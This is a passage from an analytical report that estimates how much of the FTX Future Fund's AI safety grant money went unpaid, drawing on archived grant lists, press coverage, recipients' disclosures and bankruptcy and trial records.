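The lists also included grants that recipients had declined. The July copy includes MITRE's $485,000 but not Our World in Data's $7.5 million, because the fund made that offer only in July. The Our World in Data grant was probably on the September lists, since Fortune was still reporting it as pledged on 14 November. If both grants were in Abramovitch's total, removing them would reduce it from $132.7 million to $124.8 million.

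Neither grant was for AI safety, so removing them leaves the narrow, middle and broad counts unchanged and slightly raises AI's share of the total. McAleese's $32 million would be 24% of the September lists with the declined grants and 26% without them. No AI safety group on the July copy is known to have turned down its grant, but a recipient could easily have done so without announcing it.

The omissions matter more for AI. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX*, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning advanced AI systems, disclosed funding from the Future Fund, but the July copy does not list that funding. It may have been added in September, or the fund may never have listed it. The July copy also omits the staff-led AI grant of about $5 million, which alone is worth more than a third of the middle count.

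A grant missing from the list may still have been paid. The July copy omits 1Day Sooner's first grant, of $25,000, but the group told Bloomberg News that it had already spent the money. Some of the missing AI grants could also have been paid.

Grants from September, October and early November are the hardest to estimate because most of them probably never appeared in public. They are also the most likely to have gone unpaid, given the delays between approval and payment. The archived lists are therefore more likely to understate the fund's AI safety commitments than to overstate them, and the missing grants may account for a large part of the unpaid money.

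## Press reports and unnamed insiders

The only public figure for the whole shortfall comes from Bloomberg News, which reported on 30 November 2022 that the Future Fund would never pay some $90 million of the grants it had promised. Bloomberg Law ran the story as *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Seen in All Corners of Empire* (2022), and FA Magazine reprinted it in full as *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire*. The figure came from one person "familiar with the matter", who asked not to be named because the information was private.

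### The $90 million figure

Bloomberg did not explain how the person knew the amount or mention any document that confirmed it. But the article has several other details from a person familiar with the fund, apparently the same one. This person knew that the public list of grants was overdue for its quarterly update, that the FTX Foundation paid most grants, and that North Dimension, one of the bankrupt companies, paid some that did not count as charitable under US tax law. The person said that about $10 million of North Dimension's payments fell within the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which made them the most likely to be clawed back.

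Someone who could estimate one company's payments over three months had probably seen the fund's payment records or spoken to somebody who had, so the $90 million figure is credible as a rough estimate. It is unlikely to be exact, since Bloomberg also described the fund's bookkeeping as chaotic.

The fund had already paid the $10 million, so it is separate from the $90 million. The $10 million also suggests that the fund was still paying out substantial sums between mid-August and November.

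Bloomberg tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients listed on the fund's website, but many declined to be interviewed or did not reply. FA Magazine's reprint names or describes four recipients who never got their money. Their grants total about $14.6 million, nearly all of it for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The replies confirm that the shortfall was large, but they account for only about a sixth of the $90 million, and the rest depends on the unnamed source.

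It is unclear whether the source used the fund's internal records or the total on its website. A figure based on the internal records should include grants approved in September, October and early November, while one based on the website would leave them out and understate the shortfall. The internal records seem more likely, because the source knew the website was out of date.

The $90 million figure could also be too high. Whoever calculated it may have subtracted payments from approved grants without removing the roughly $8 million that MITRE and Our World in Data had declined. The real shortfall would then be about $82 million. Bloomberg wrote of "grants", but the fund's own totals combined grants with investments in companies. The July copy of its lists included $18 million of investments, and any that the fund had not yet paid for could be part of the $90 million.

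A looser meaning of "promised" would matter even more. The non-profit Goodly Labs, which had already received $500,000, told Bloomberg it had heard it could expect as much as $30 million in 2023. That alone would be a third of the $90 million. The source probably did not include money like this, since a record of approved grants would not normally list money that a group only hoped to receive the following year, but Bloomberg's wording does not rule it out.

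The source gave no breakdown by cause, so the amount for AI safety is unknown. Multiplying the $90 million by AI's share of all commitments would give a reliable estimate only if the fund had paid its AI grants at about the same rate as the others. A few large grants could easily make those rates differ. For example, the Centre for Effective Altruism's $13.9 million was about 15% of the reported shortfall, and if the fund had paid it in March, AI's share of the unpaid money would have been noticeably higher.

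### A different $90 million

Bloomberg's figure of $90 million that the Future Fund failed to give is easy to confuse with the $90 million it had reportedly already given. The New York Times said in a mid-November 2022 article, reprinted by Khaleej Times, that the FTX Foundation had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. The foundation had supplied these figures in October, before the collapse.

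The Times warned that it was unclear how much of the money had reached recipients and how much was due in instalments over several years. If the foundation meant money already paid, the two figures can be added together, and the fund would have committed about $180 million, or somewhat more if it made further payments before it collapsed. The $160 million on its website would then be incomplete, which would support ChainCatcher's higher total of $210 million.

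But the foundation's $90 million figure may have referred to commitments. The grants listed in the July copy total $91.3 million, so somebody at the foundation could have taken the figure from an old version of the website. The main reason to doubt this is that the website showed $160 million by October, and the foundation had little reason to give a newspaper a much smaller number. Neither explanation is strong enough to settle how much the fund had committed.

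The same month, Bankman-Fried confirmed to the Times that there was no endowment. He described his giving as "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because too little of his wealth was in cash. A shortfall of tens of millions of dollars could therefore appear within days.

The Associated Press published a larger total. The FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had donated $190 million, and the Future Fund had announced plans to donate "an additional" $100 million (Gamboa, 2022). The $190 million included donations from organisations other than the Future Fund, so subtracting Bloomberg's $90 million from it would not show how much the fund had paid. The $100 million was only the fund's launch target, so it should not be added to the $190 million.

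### The $530 million for AI organisations

The largest figure in the coverage of AI funding also came from The New York Times. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarised the Times as reporting that FTX had "given or promised" more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. About $500 million of this went to Anthropic, a company that develops AI models and studies their safety.

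Anthropic announced the money as part of a $580 million Series B, a funding round in which investors receive shares in the company. Bankman-Fried led the round. The other investors included his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic did not mention the Future Fund in the announcement.

The $500 million was an investment that Anthropic had already received, so it is not part of the shortfall. Subtracting it leaves a little over $30 million, which fits the same article's statement that the Future Fund had earmarked $30 million for AI safety and is close to McAleese's estimate of $32 million. The two estimates may not be independent, since McAleese and the Times could both have used the fund's public lists.

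The remaining $30 million cannot be treated as unpaid either, because "given or promised" covers both money that recipients had received and money they were still waiting for. The DeepLearning.AI article also reported fears that recipients would have to return their funding, which could apply only to grants already paid. It said that the fund "gave" $1.5 million to Cornell and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, but did not specify whether those grants had been paid or only approved.

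The Times seems to have used a broad definition of AI safety, since it counted more than 70 organisations. In the July copy, only 24 of the 34 grants in the middle count were for organisations or universities. The Times must therefore have included many later grants, counted individuals as organisations, or included projects less closely connected to AI safety. It could have done all three. The article says that the fund devoted $6 million to reducing problems with large language models, such as the production of misinformation. Ought's $5 million for Elicit probably accounts for most of this, but many definitions of AI safety exclude misinformation.

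The article gives $1.25 million as the amount of the Alignment Research Center's grant, which is missing from the July copy. Adding it would raise the narrow count from $9.7 million to about $11 million.

### Awarded, pledged and spent

Most other journalists used the fund's own totals of $132 million and $160 million but described the money in different ways. Only some warned that the fund might not have paid all of it.

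*Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* (Service, 2022), in *Science*, reported that the fund had awarded grants and "investments" worth $132 million, but that it was unclear how much of the money it had distributed. On the same day, Kahn wrote in Fortune that the status of the fund's grants was unclear, and that the fund said it had awarded $160 million. A day later, *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune newsletter, described the $160 million as "pledged" and treated Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic as separate from the fund's grants.

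| Report | Date | Amount | Wording | Warning about payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaleej Times (New York Times) | November 2022 | $90M | Given away | Amount received unclear |
| Service | 14 November 2022 | $132M | Awarded | Amount distributed unclear |
| Kahn, news article | 14 November 2022 | $160M | Awarded | Status of grants unclear |
| Kahn, newsletter | 15 November 2022 | $160M | Pledged | Most grants unlikely to be honoured |
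| Howcroft (Reuters) | 6 April 2023 | $132M | Spent | None for the total |

"Awarded" and "pledged" both accurately describe committed money, but "spent" is wrong. The main example in Howcroft's own article was Kettnaker, the Cambridge student whose grant never arrived. Even clearer evidence is the $13.9 million grant that the Centre for Effective Altruism never received. The fund had promised it in March and still listed it on the July copy, so it was almost certainly part of the $132 million June total. The fund could therefore have spent no more than about $118 million of that total.

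A smaller figure in the Reuters article has the same problem. Howcroft calculated from announcements on the fund's website that university-linked research projects had received more than $13 million. This was the amount the fund had promised them, and an unknown part of it was never paid.

The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, cited the fund's website as saying that it "had made" US$160 million of grants and investments. That wording is ambiguous because making a grant can mean either approving it or paying it. In a question on the EA Forum, ZekeFaux, who had written a profile of Bankman-Fried for Bloomberg, noted that the website listed $160 million in committed grants and asked how much the fund had actually paid out.

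Journalists also disagreed about the launch target. On 11 November, Fortune carried a report that FTX had planned to give $1 billion through the Future Fund, at $100 million a year. Four days later, Kahn's newsletter put the promise at up to $1 billion a year. The fund's actual target was $100 million to $1 billion for 2022 alone.

### How committed money became lost money

Some later summaries treat the whole $160 million as a loss. One on the Longterm Wiki refers to "160M USD in lost Future Fund commitments", and another says that about $160 million of committed grants "were not disbursed". Both would be correct only if the fund had committed exactly $160 million and paid none of it. But 1Day Sooner received two grants totaling $375,000, and Bloomberg's source described millions of dollars in payments from North Dimension alone.

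The error probably came from combining two true statements. The fund said in September that it had made $160 million of grants, and in November its staff said that they would probably be unable to honour many of them. A reader who overlooked the word "many" would conclude that the whole $160 million had disappeared. Kahn's newsletter had already changed "many" to "most".

"Most" may have been right, at least if it referred to money. Bloomberg's $90 million is 56% of $160 million, but 43% of ChainCatcher's $210 million. The proportion of grants is harder to judge because grant sizes varied so much. The fund could have paid most of its grants and still owed most of the money if a few of the largest grants were unpaid.

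The Longterm Wiki also makes the opposite mistake, treating every approved grant as paid. Its page says the fund "distributed $132 million in 262 grants" in its first four months. The $160 million committed by September included at least some of the grants in that June total. If the fund had paid out $132 million and lost a separate $160 million of commitments, it would have committed $292 million in total, far more than any contemporary report suggested.

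That page also lists about $32 million of the $132 million as going to AI safety, but McAleese's $32 million covers grants up to August, while the $132 million covers grants only up to mid-June. Dividing one by the other gives AI safety a 24% share, compared with the 15% that the fund reported for AI in June. Applying the 24% to a supposed loss of $160 million would give about $39 million in unpaid AI safety grants, more than McAleese estimated the fund had committed to the field.

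## What recipients disclosed

A few recipients have said publicly whether their money arrived. Statements from AI safety groups suggest they received about $5.5 million, most of which went to Lightcone Infrastructure. A $6.6 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical alignment research, apparently never arrived. It is still unclear how much the fund paid most of the other recipients on the archived lists.

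### AI safety organisations

The Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022 and still had most of it when FTX collapsed. In a statement on its website, it said it believed the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside. In 2024 it added that it had returned the grant, minus its legal and administrative costs, to the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under their new management). The FTX Foundation had already paid this grant, so none of it was an unpaid commitment.

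Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote on the EA Forum that it had received around $4 million in grants from FTX and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse. That is about twice the $2 million grant that the Future Fund described in June 2022. The fund may have approved more money for Lightcone over the summer, or another part of FTX may have paid some of it.

The FTX estate later sued Lightcone. Another forum user took six transfer dates from the complaint: 3 March, 8 July, 13 July, 18 August, 20 September and 3 October 2022. Habryka confirmed the rough timeline but had not checked each date. FTX was therefore still sending Lightcone money less than six weeks before the bankruptcy.

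The estate's claim came to about $5 million because it included a $1 million escrow deposit that FTX had covered for a property purchase. The sale closed on 4 November, and the deposit was due back at about the time FTX failed. The escrow company could not reach North Dimension, the FTX company that was supposed to receive it. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the deposit, so it should not count as a grant.

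How much of the $4 million counts as AI safety funding depends on the definition, and a narrow one would exclude much of it. Habryka said the money went mostly on Lightcone's offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. In its fundraising appeal *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure says it serves both AI safety researchers and the rationality community, a movement concerned with clearer reasoning.

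AI Safety Camp runs online research projects for people testing whether a career in AI safety would suit them. In a later appeal for donations, it said that FTX money had paid for some of its past grants and that it had frozen $255,000 to cover possible clawback claims. The organisers had little reason to freeze more than they had received, so they had probably received at least $255,000, about 88% of the $290,000 grant on the July copy of the fund's lists. The camp could have spent the other $35,000 before the collapse, or never received it.

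Freezing the money affected the camp much as losing it would have. The camp had to hold back a year's salary for three staff, its operations coordinator left, and the two remaining organisers ran the next edition as volunteers.

Redwood's case matters most for the shortfall, but the evidence for it is weaker. Outside critics wrote that the Future Fund had granted Redwood $6.6 million but that Redwood never received it. They had shown Redwood a draft and thanked it for corrections, which makes a serious error less likely. They also gave $6.6 million as two-thirds of a separate $10 million grant from Open Philanthropy. They could have confused the two amounts, but the match is probably a coincidence.

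The Redwood grant is too large to fit into the fund's June breakdown. The open-call and staff-led AI grants came to about $5 million each, and Ought's $5 million left about $6 million for all the other AI regrants. The fund must have approved Redwood's grant after mid-June, unless it filed it under a heading other than AI. McAleese's estimate includes about $8 million that the June figures and the Long-Term Future Fund do not account for. If the Redwood grant was on the September lists, it could explain most of that amount. If the fund approved it later, total AI safety commitments were probably higher than McAleese's $32 million.

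The table combines these accounts with four other large grants whose payment status is unknown.

| Recipient | Promised | Arrived | Did not arrive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $6.6M | $0 | $6.6M | Outside critics, who showed Redwood a draft |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | $1.25M | $0 | Alignment Research Center |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | At least $4M | About $4M | Unknown | Habryka |
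| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Probably at least $255,000 | Probably at most $35,000 | AI Safety Camp and the July copy |
| Ought | $5M | Unknown | Unknown | July copy |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3.9M | Unknown | Unknown | The fund's commitment only |
| Cornell University | $1.5M | Unknown | Unknown | July copy; no reply to Howcroft |
| UC Berkeley, two grants | $1.4M | Unknown | Unknown | July copy |

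The four recipients whose payments are unknown were due a total of $11.8 million, more than twice what AI safety groups are known to have received. The amount paid to Ought alone could change the shortfall by $5 million.

A zero in the table applies only to the grant in that row, because an organisation could receive one grant but not another. Habryka noted that the US arm of Effective Ventures had asked a court to let it return all $22.5 million it received from FTX in 2022. Yet the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of the Effective Ventures group, never received its $13.9 million grant.

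### Individuals and regrants

Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student, is the clearest example of an individual who lost a whole grant. His $158,000 was for tuition of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. It would have covered a little under three years of his four-year degree at the exchange rate in Howcroft's article, so the full cost of the degree would overstate the unpaid commitment.

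Kettnaker's grant belongs in the fund-wide shortfall, but including it in the AI safety total would be a guess because it is unclear whether the research concerned AI safety.

Another recipient, a student in the United States, had received more than $150,000, almost the same amount as Kettnaker was promised, and told Howcroft that they were trying to return it. The student also believed that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000 each. That seems high, since the fund had approved only 119 grants under $50,000 by mid-June, for all causes and kinds of recipient. The student based this estimate on the numbers in online groups, which could have included people funded through other programmes.

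Three regrants outside AI safety give a better idea of how the regranting programme paid. The research organisation Topos Institute was awarded $30,000 in August 2022 towards a retreat on mathematical models of complex systems. In its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (19 November 2022), Topos said that it was "declining the grant and returning the funds transferred in full". Topos had already received the money, unlike MITRE and Our World in Data.

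The other two went to Canadian universities. Reevely (2022) reported in *FTX’s charitable arm funded three Canadian scholars* that the University of Toronto had received its $492,119 regrant for a forecasting platform and Western University had received $150,000 for research on resilient food. The fund had listed the first grant under June and the second under July, so both universities had their money within about five months. The University of Ottawa said its project on germ-killing plastics was under way, but would not say whether it had received a $250,000 grant from March for the work.

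All three regrants with a known outcome had arrived in full. This is some reason to think the fund had also paid much of the regrant money due to Ought and many smaller AI safety recipients. But three grants worth $672,119 are a small sample from a programme that had approved $31 million by mid-June, and none was nearly as large as Ought's.

### Grant size, timing and instalments

Kettnaker received none of a small grant, while the Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund had been in touch. Those grants must have come to at least $1.2 million, though Felger did not say how many were for AI safety.

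The approval date is not a reliable guide to whether a grant was paid either. The Centre for Effective Altruism was still waiting in November for its March grant, but Topos received its August grant within about three months. The pandemic charity 1Day Sooner had received all $350,000 of its second grant by August, according to Bloomberg News. Paperwork, the recipient's own plans or scheduled instalments could have caused the delays.

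Large grants still account for most of the known unpaid money. Redwood and the Centre for Effective Altruism were together due $20.5 million, about 130 times as much as Kettnaker. A few more unpaid grants that large would add more to the total than all the unpaid student grants combined.

Lightcone's six transfers could have been instalments of one or two large grants, separate grants, or a mix of both, with the escrow deposit among them. If they were instalments, the fund was paying some large recipients every month or two, and Lightcone could have been due another payment when FTX failed. Habryka did not mention any unpaid balance.

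The best example of a grant with known yearly instalments comes from outside the Future Fund. ProPublica (2022) said it had received $1.6 million, or 32%, of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation. If the Future Fund had also paid Ought and Cornell 32% of their combined $6.5 million, about $4.4 million would have been outstanding. But the family foundation arranged its grants separately, and there is no evidence that either AI grant followed a similar schedule.

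### Grants in charity accounts

Tax filings and annual reports could fill some of these gaps, but a Future Fund grant can appear in them in several ways. US charities that use accrual accounting, which records income when they earn it or become entitled to it, generally count an unconditional promise as income immediately. They list any unpaid part as a receivable, or money owed to them. If they later decide the money will not come, they write it off.

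Suppose the fund promised a charity $600,000 in three equal instalments and paid one before the collapse. The charity might report $600,000 of contributions for 2022, although it had received only $200,000. The unpaid $400,000 would appear first as a receivable and then as a write-off. A charity that uses cash accounting would report only the $200,000, so its accounts would not show the unpaid commitment.

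Unpaid money is harder to find in a charity's accounts if the grant had conditions. If the charity had to reach a research milestone before each payment, it would generally not record the later instalments until it had reached those milestones. Its accounts could then show no receivable and no write-off, even though the Future Fund had counted all $600,000 as committed.

A charity's disclosures also depend on when its financial year ended. Accounts for a year that ended in June 2022 could show the $400,000 as an ordinary receivable, with the loss appearing only in the following year's accounts. A charity that planned to return its first instalment might also record a $200,000 liability to the FTX estate. Because the charity had already received that money, adding it to the write-off would overstate the unpaid commitment by half.

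The right filing can also be hard to find. Public copies of US charities' tax returns usually leave out donors' names, so a write-off of the right size may have nothing to do with FTX. Lightcone was legally a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate non-profit, so its grants would appear in that organisation's accounts. Habryka had set up a company called Lightcone Infrastructure Inc., but its only real activity had been a $50 bank deposit. Someone searching under Lightcone's own name could easily conclude that it had received nothing. University accounts are usually too large for a single research grant to stand out, and individuals do not publish accounts.

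None of the amounts in the recipient table comes from a tax filing. The most useful entry in such a filing would be a write-off listed under the Future Fund's name, with the amounts originally promised and received.

### Applications from stranded grantees

Open Philanthropy came closest to collecting from every grantee both the amount the Future Fund had promised and how much of it was unpaid. After the collapse, it invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on biosecurity, AI risk or building the long-termist effective altruism community, and its application form asked for both amounts.

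Adding up the AI safety applicants' answers, after removing any double counting, would give a minimum for the shortfall. Double counting is possible because Open Philanthropy also accepted applications from people who had been expecting money from another grantee. For example, if the Long-Term Future Fund had lost a payment it planned to pass on to researchers, both the fund and the researchers might have reported it.

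Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the totals. Five months after the call, a forum user asked how many grants the programme had made and how much they were worth, and nobody answered under the post. The grants it did announce are only a partial census:

- Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for individuals who needed to change their career plans after losing Future Fund support. It listed grants to organisations and many other recipients separately.
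- Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise, meaning how they perform on data they did not see in training.

These two amounts total about $1.1 million, but that is not necessarily how much the Future Fund left unpaid. Open Philanthropy chose its own grant sizes and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. It also considered people who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for creditors. Some of the career grants could have gone to people outside AI safety.

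The July copy has no AI safety grant to the University of Maryland, so Goldstein had presumably won Future Fund support that the fund approved later or never listed. The original amount could have been more or less than $350,000.

A replacement grant does not necessarily mean that FTX money went unpaid. The Alignment Research Center had already received its FTX grant and decided to return $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy gave it the same amount in general support in November 2022. The grant's description does not mention FTX, but the timing and the amount make a connection likely. Counting this grant as a sign of unpaid FTX money would overstate the unpaid total by $1.25 million.

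Open Philanthropy's overall spending only roughly indicates the size of the rescue. In *New roles on my team*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) described working full-time on "FTXFF bailout grants" from soon after joining its grantmaking staff in late 2022 until about January 2023. Most of the applicants Cotra assessed were academics with their own research groups. Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended around $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022, but did not say how much of this was for the rescue. Redwood's $10 million was probably part of that total, which would leave at most $15 million for the rescue and all other technical grants that year.

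A search under AI would miss some of the rescue grants. In its review of 2022, Open Philanthropy listed the programme under effective altruism community growth and described the career grants similarly. Goldstein's grant was categorised under risks from advanced AI.

Nonlinear, another organisation in the effective altruism community, offered faster but much smaller help. On 13 November, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) invited grantees to apply for less than $10,000 each. Nonlinear had a small budget and later sent applicants to Open Philanthropy and other funders. Some people may have applied to both schemes, so adding the applicant totals could count them twice.

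### Who spoke and who stayed silent

The recipients that spoke publicly were not a random sample. The Alignment Research Center and Topos had a good reason to publish statements, since they were returning money and could explain why. The Alignment Research Center called its decision "particularly straightforward" because most of the money was unspent and other donors were willing to replace it. An organisation that had already spent its grant on salaries had a harder choice about whether to return the money, and more to lose from discussing it.

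Lawyers encouraged such organisations to keep quiet. Habryka interviewed several bankruptcy lawyers over a period of months, and remembered that all of them advised Lightcone not to reply to the FTX estate yet. They warned that the estate could use anything Lightcone said against the organisation. Habryka later thought that not replying had been a mistake. Howcroft reported similar caution in April 2023, quoting Felger as saying that many recipients were going to "sit tight".

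This risk applied mainly to people who had received money. Someone whose only grant never arrived had nothing to give back and could speak more freely, as Kettnaker did. Legal caution should therefore make unpaid grants easier to find than paid ones, but public promises to return money reveal paid grants. Some unpaid recipients also had reasons to stay quiet, such as not wanting to alarm their staff or other donors.

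It is hard to tell which effect was stronger, so the known cases cannot give a reliable payment rate. The table lists about $5.5 million that arrived and $6.6 million that did not, which would imply that the fund paid 45% of its AI safety money. But Lightcone and Redwood account for almost nine-tenths of the combined amount. Including Ought's $5 million would raise the rate to about 61% if Ought received all of it, or lower the rate to about 32% if it received nothing.

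## Bankruptcy and trial records

Court records show that FTX paid at least $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Adding payments reported by recipients brings the known total for AI safety groups to about $12 million. The records contain much less about unpaid grants, because the FTX estate's lawyers were looking for money that had left the companies.

The records also contain several totals for FTX's charitable giving and its recovery, but none of them measures what the Future Fund paid.

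| Amount | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Over $200M | Donations from the whole FTX Group to more than 300 non-profits | Before the bankruptcy |
| Over $71M | Money that the FTX Foundation and Latona Biosciences allegedly took for life sciences projects | February to October 2022 |
| About $70M | Donations that more than 50 non-profits returned without a lawsuit | Up to March 2024 |
| About $25M | Donations in the FTX companies' March 2023 filings | Probably the two years before the bankruptcy |
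| $19M | Customers' cash that went to the FTX Foundation | Up to June 2022 |

### Donations from the whole FTX Group

In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Robert Cleary, to review the investigations into FTX. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) described a list from Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's main law firm, of more than 1,200 donations. The estate's lawyers had contacted more than 300 non-profits that had together received over $200 million. They had collected about $70 million from over 50 of them without going to court.

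The 1,200 donations are not comparable with the 262 grants and investments that the Future Fund had approved by June 2022. Cleary cited the list of donations as a spreadsheet of "Charitable Contribution Transfers", so a grant that FTX paid in instalments may take up several lines. Lightcone's six transfers, for example, could account for six of the 1,200.

Many of the donations were also unrelated to the Future Fund. Cleary named the FTX Foundation as only one of the entities that made them. The estate alleged, for example, that Bankman-Fried's father, Joseph Bankman, directed more than $5.5 million to Stanford University, where he was a law professor. Cleary's total is close to the $190 million that the FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had given.

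Not all of the foundation's own money went to Future Fund grants. In a lawsuit, the estate alleged that the foundation and Latona Biosciences Group, which the estate called a "sham non-profit company", took more than $71 million from FTX and Alameda accounts. According to The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M*, the money went into the life sciences between February and October 2022, including to Lumen Bioscience and GreenLight Biosciences. Beckstead, who also ran the foundation, was one of the defendants. By May 2024 the estate had settled with every defendant except Bankman-Fried.

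Counting the $71 million as Future Fund grants would be a large error, since it is more than half of the $132 million that the fund had approved by mid-June. The error is easy to make because the dates and the people overlap so much. Some of the $71 million may also be Future Fund money, because the July copy of the fund's lists included $18 million of investments, mostly in medical technology. Subtracting the $71 million from the $200 million would not isolate the Future Fund either, because the $200 million covers non-profits, while much of the Latona money went to companies.

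The $200 million also leaves out some money that the Future Fund did pay. It excludes grants to individuals, and the lawyers started with the largest donations and concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing. The cutoff is unclear, but Molly, a lawyer at Open Philanthropy, knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money back.

Sullivan & Cromwell's spreadsheet is probably the best existing record of what FTX paid to charities. Someone who compared it with the Future Fund's internal list of approved grants could work out most of the shortfall, recipient by recipient. Neither document is known to be public.

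### Grants from accounts holding customers' money

According to Ray's second interim report for the estate, which PYMNTS dated to 26 June 2023, FTX had publicly promised the foundation at least 1% of its fee revenue. The money for the grants actually came from various bank accounts, including several in which FTX had mixed customers' deposits with its own funds. Some of it went through the foundation, and some went directly from an FTX company to the recipient.

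Ray gave two examples of direct payments, both from a North Dimension account. On 19 May 2022 the foundation authorised $300,000 for an individual to write a book about how to work out humans' "utility function" (roughly, what people value). On 30 June it funded a $400,000 grant to a group that made animated YouTube videos about effective altruism and rationality.

The book grant is almost certainly Brian Christian's $300,000 for a book on human values and AI, which is listed on the July copy. The fund had therefore paid at least one of the larger grants to individuals in the middle count of AI safety grants. The video grant was probably for Rational Animations, which the middle count does not include. Ray described a single transfer for each grant, which suggests that the foundation did not routinely pay grants of this size in instalments.

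The FTX companies' March 2023 filings listed about $25 million of donations, an eighth of the total that Cleary reported a year later. On the standard form, each bankrupt company lists the charitable gifts it made in the previous two years. The FTX Foundation, later renamed FTX Philanthropy, was not one of the bankrupt companies, so grants from its own account would not appear. The companies filed only four months after the collapse, while Ray's staff were still reconstructing the accounts, so the filings may also have omitted many payments.

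A still smaller figure, $19 million, comes from Bankman-Fried's 2023 criminal trial, where Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, testified about the use of customers' money. In *FTX Failure*, a set of slides about the investigation, Easton calculated that in June 2022 FTX owed its customers $11.3 billion in ordinary currency but had only $2.3 billion of it in the bank. Of the missing money, he calculated that FTX had spent $19 million on the FTX Foundation and $500 million on the investment in Anthropic.

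This $19 million is a poor estimate of what the Future Fund paid, even up to June. It covers customers' cash but not their cryptocurrency. It also probably covers only transfers to the foundation itself, in which case grants that North Dimension wired directly to recipients would be counted elsewhere, such as in the $3.1 billion that Easton labelled "Other". It excludes five of the six transfers to Lightcone because they came later.

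### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety researches the risks of AI and tries to draw attention to them. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023, signed by several heads of AI companies, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court to make the center hand over information about its FTX money. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reported that the center received $6.5 million between May and September 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) gave the amount as "at least $6.5 million", so there may have been more.

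According to the estate, the center had refused to provide an accounting voluntarily. A phone call in August and emails in early October did not resolve the dispute, and the center did not answer a formal request on 10 October. According to Cleary, the lawyers had to ask the court to compel one organisation, which was probably the center. There is no known public report of what the center eventually disclosed or whether it returned any money.

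Without that accounting, the payments are hard to match to particular grants. No entry in the July copy names the center as the recipient, but the center ran ML Safety Scholars, so the middle count may already include up to $490,000 of the $6.5 million.

Most of the rest could be the unnamed staff-led AI grant of about $5 million. The payments to the center began in May, which fits the timing, and few AI safety groups received that much from FTX. If so, the fund paid about a quarter of its June AI money to the center, and at most about $15 million of the $20 million could have gone unpaid.

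The fund may instead have approved most of the center's money over the summer. In that case, the center's $6.5 million and Redwood's $6.6 million would total $13.1 million in new AI safety grants, slightly more than the $12 million McAleese's estimates imply for the whole period after June, and McAleese's $32 million would be too low.

The $6.5 million is separate from Redwood's grant, which apparently never arrived. The estate's request concerned only money that FTX had already sent, so the center could still have been waiting for further instalments in November.

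### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the United States and the United Kingdom, was the legal home of several effective altruism projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It announced that the two charities had together paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022.

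The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) gives a smaller repayment of $4,246,503.16 because the commission regulates charities in England and Wales and examined only the UK arm. The rest of the combined total, $22,540,000, matches the settlement with the US arm.

| Part of Effective Ventures | Repaid to the FTX estate |
|---|---|
| US arm | $22,540,000 |
| UK arm | $4,246,503 |
| Both | $26,786,503 |

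Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024) put the UK repayment at $4.3 million. That figure may come from subtracting a rounded $22.5 million from a rounded $26.8 million.

The US arm kept another $2.7 million or so that it had received in 2018 and 2019, and the estate effectively gave up trying to recover it, according to a reply to a post by Habryka in *Habryka's quick takes*.

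The same discussion gives some details from the estate's court filing about what the US arm's 2022 money was for. Most was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. The Atlas Fellowship accounted for $2.5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, accounted for about $750,000 each.

The Long-Term Future Fund's share is relevant to how much AI safety money went unpaid. If the $750,000 was part of the fund's $3.9 million grant from the Future Fund, no more than about $3.15 million was still outstanding. The rest could have come through the UK arm, which received $4.2 million for all its projects, or gone unpaid.

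The Future Fund may have paid its grant to Atlas in instalments. It had approved $5 million, exactly twice the amount in the settlement, so it may have paid half and still owed the other half in November. Atlas could also have received the remainder through a different organisation.

### How clawbacks work

US law gives a bankruptcy estate two main routes to a clawback, which have different conditions and go back different lengths of time.

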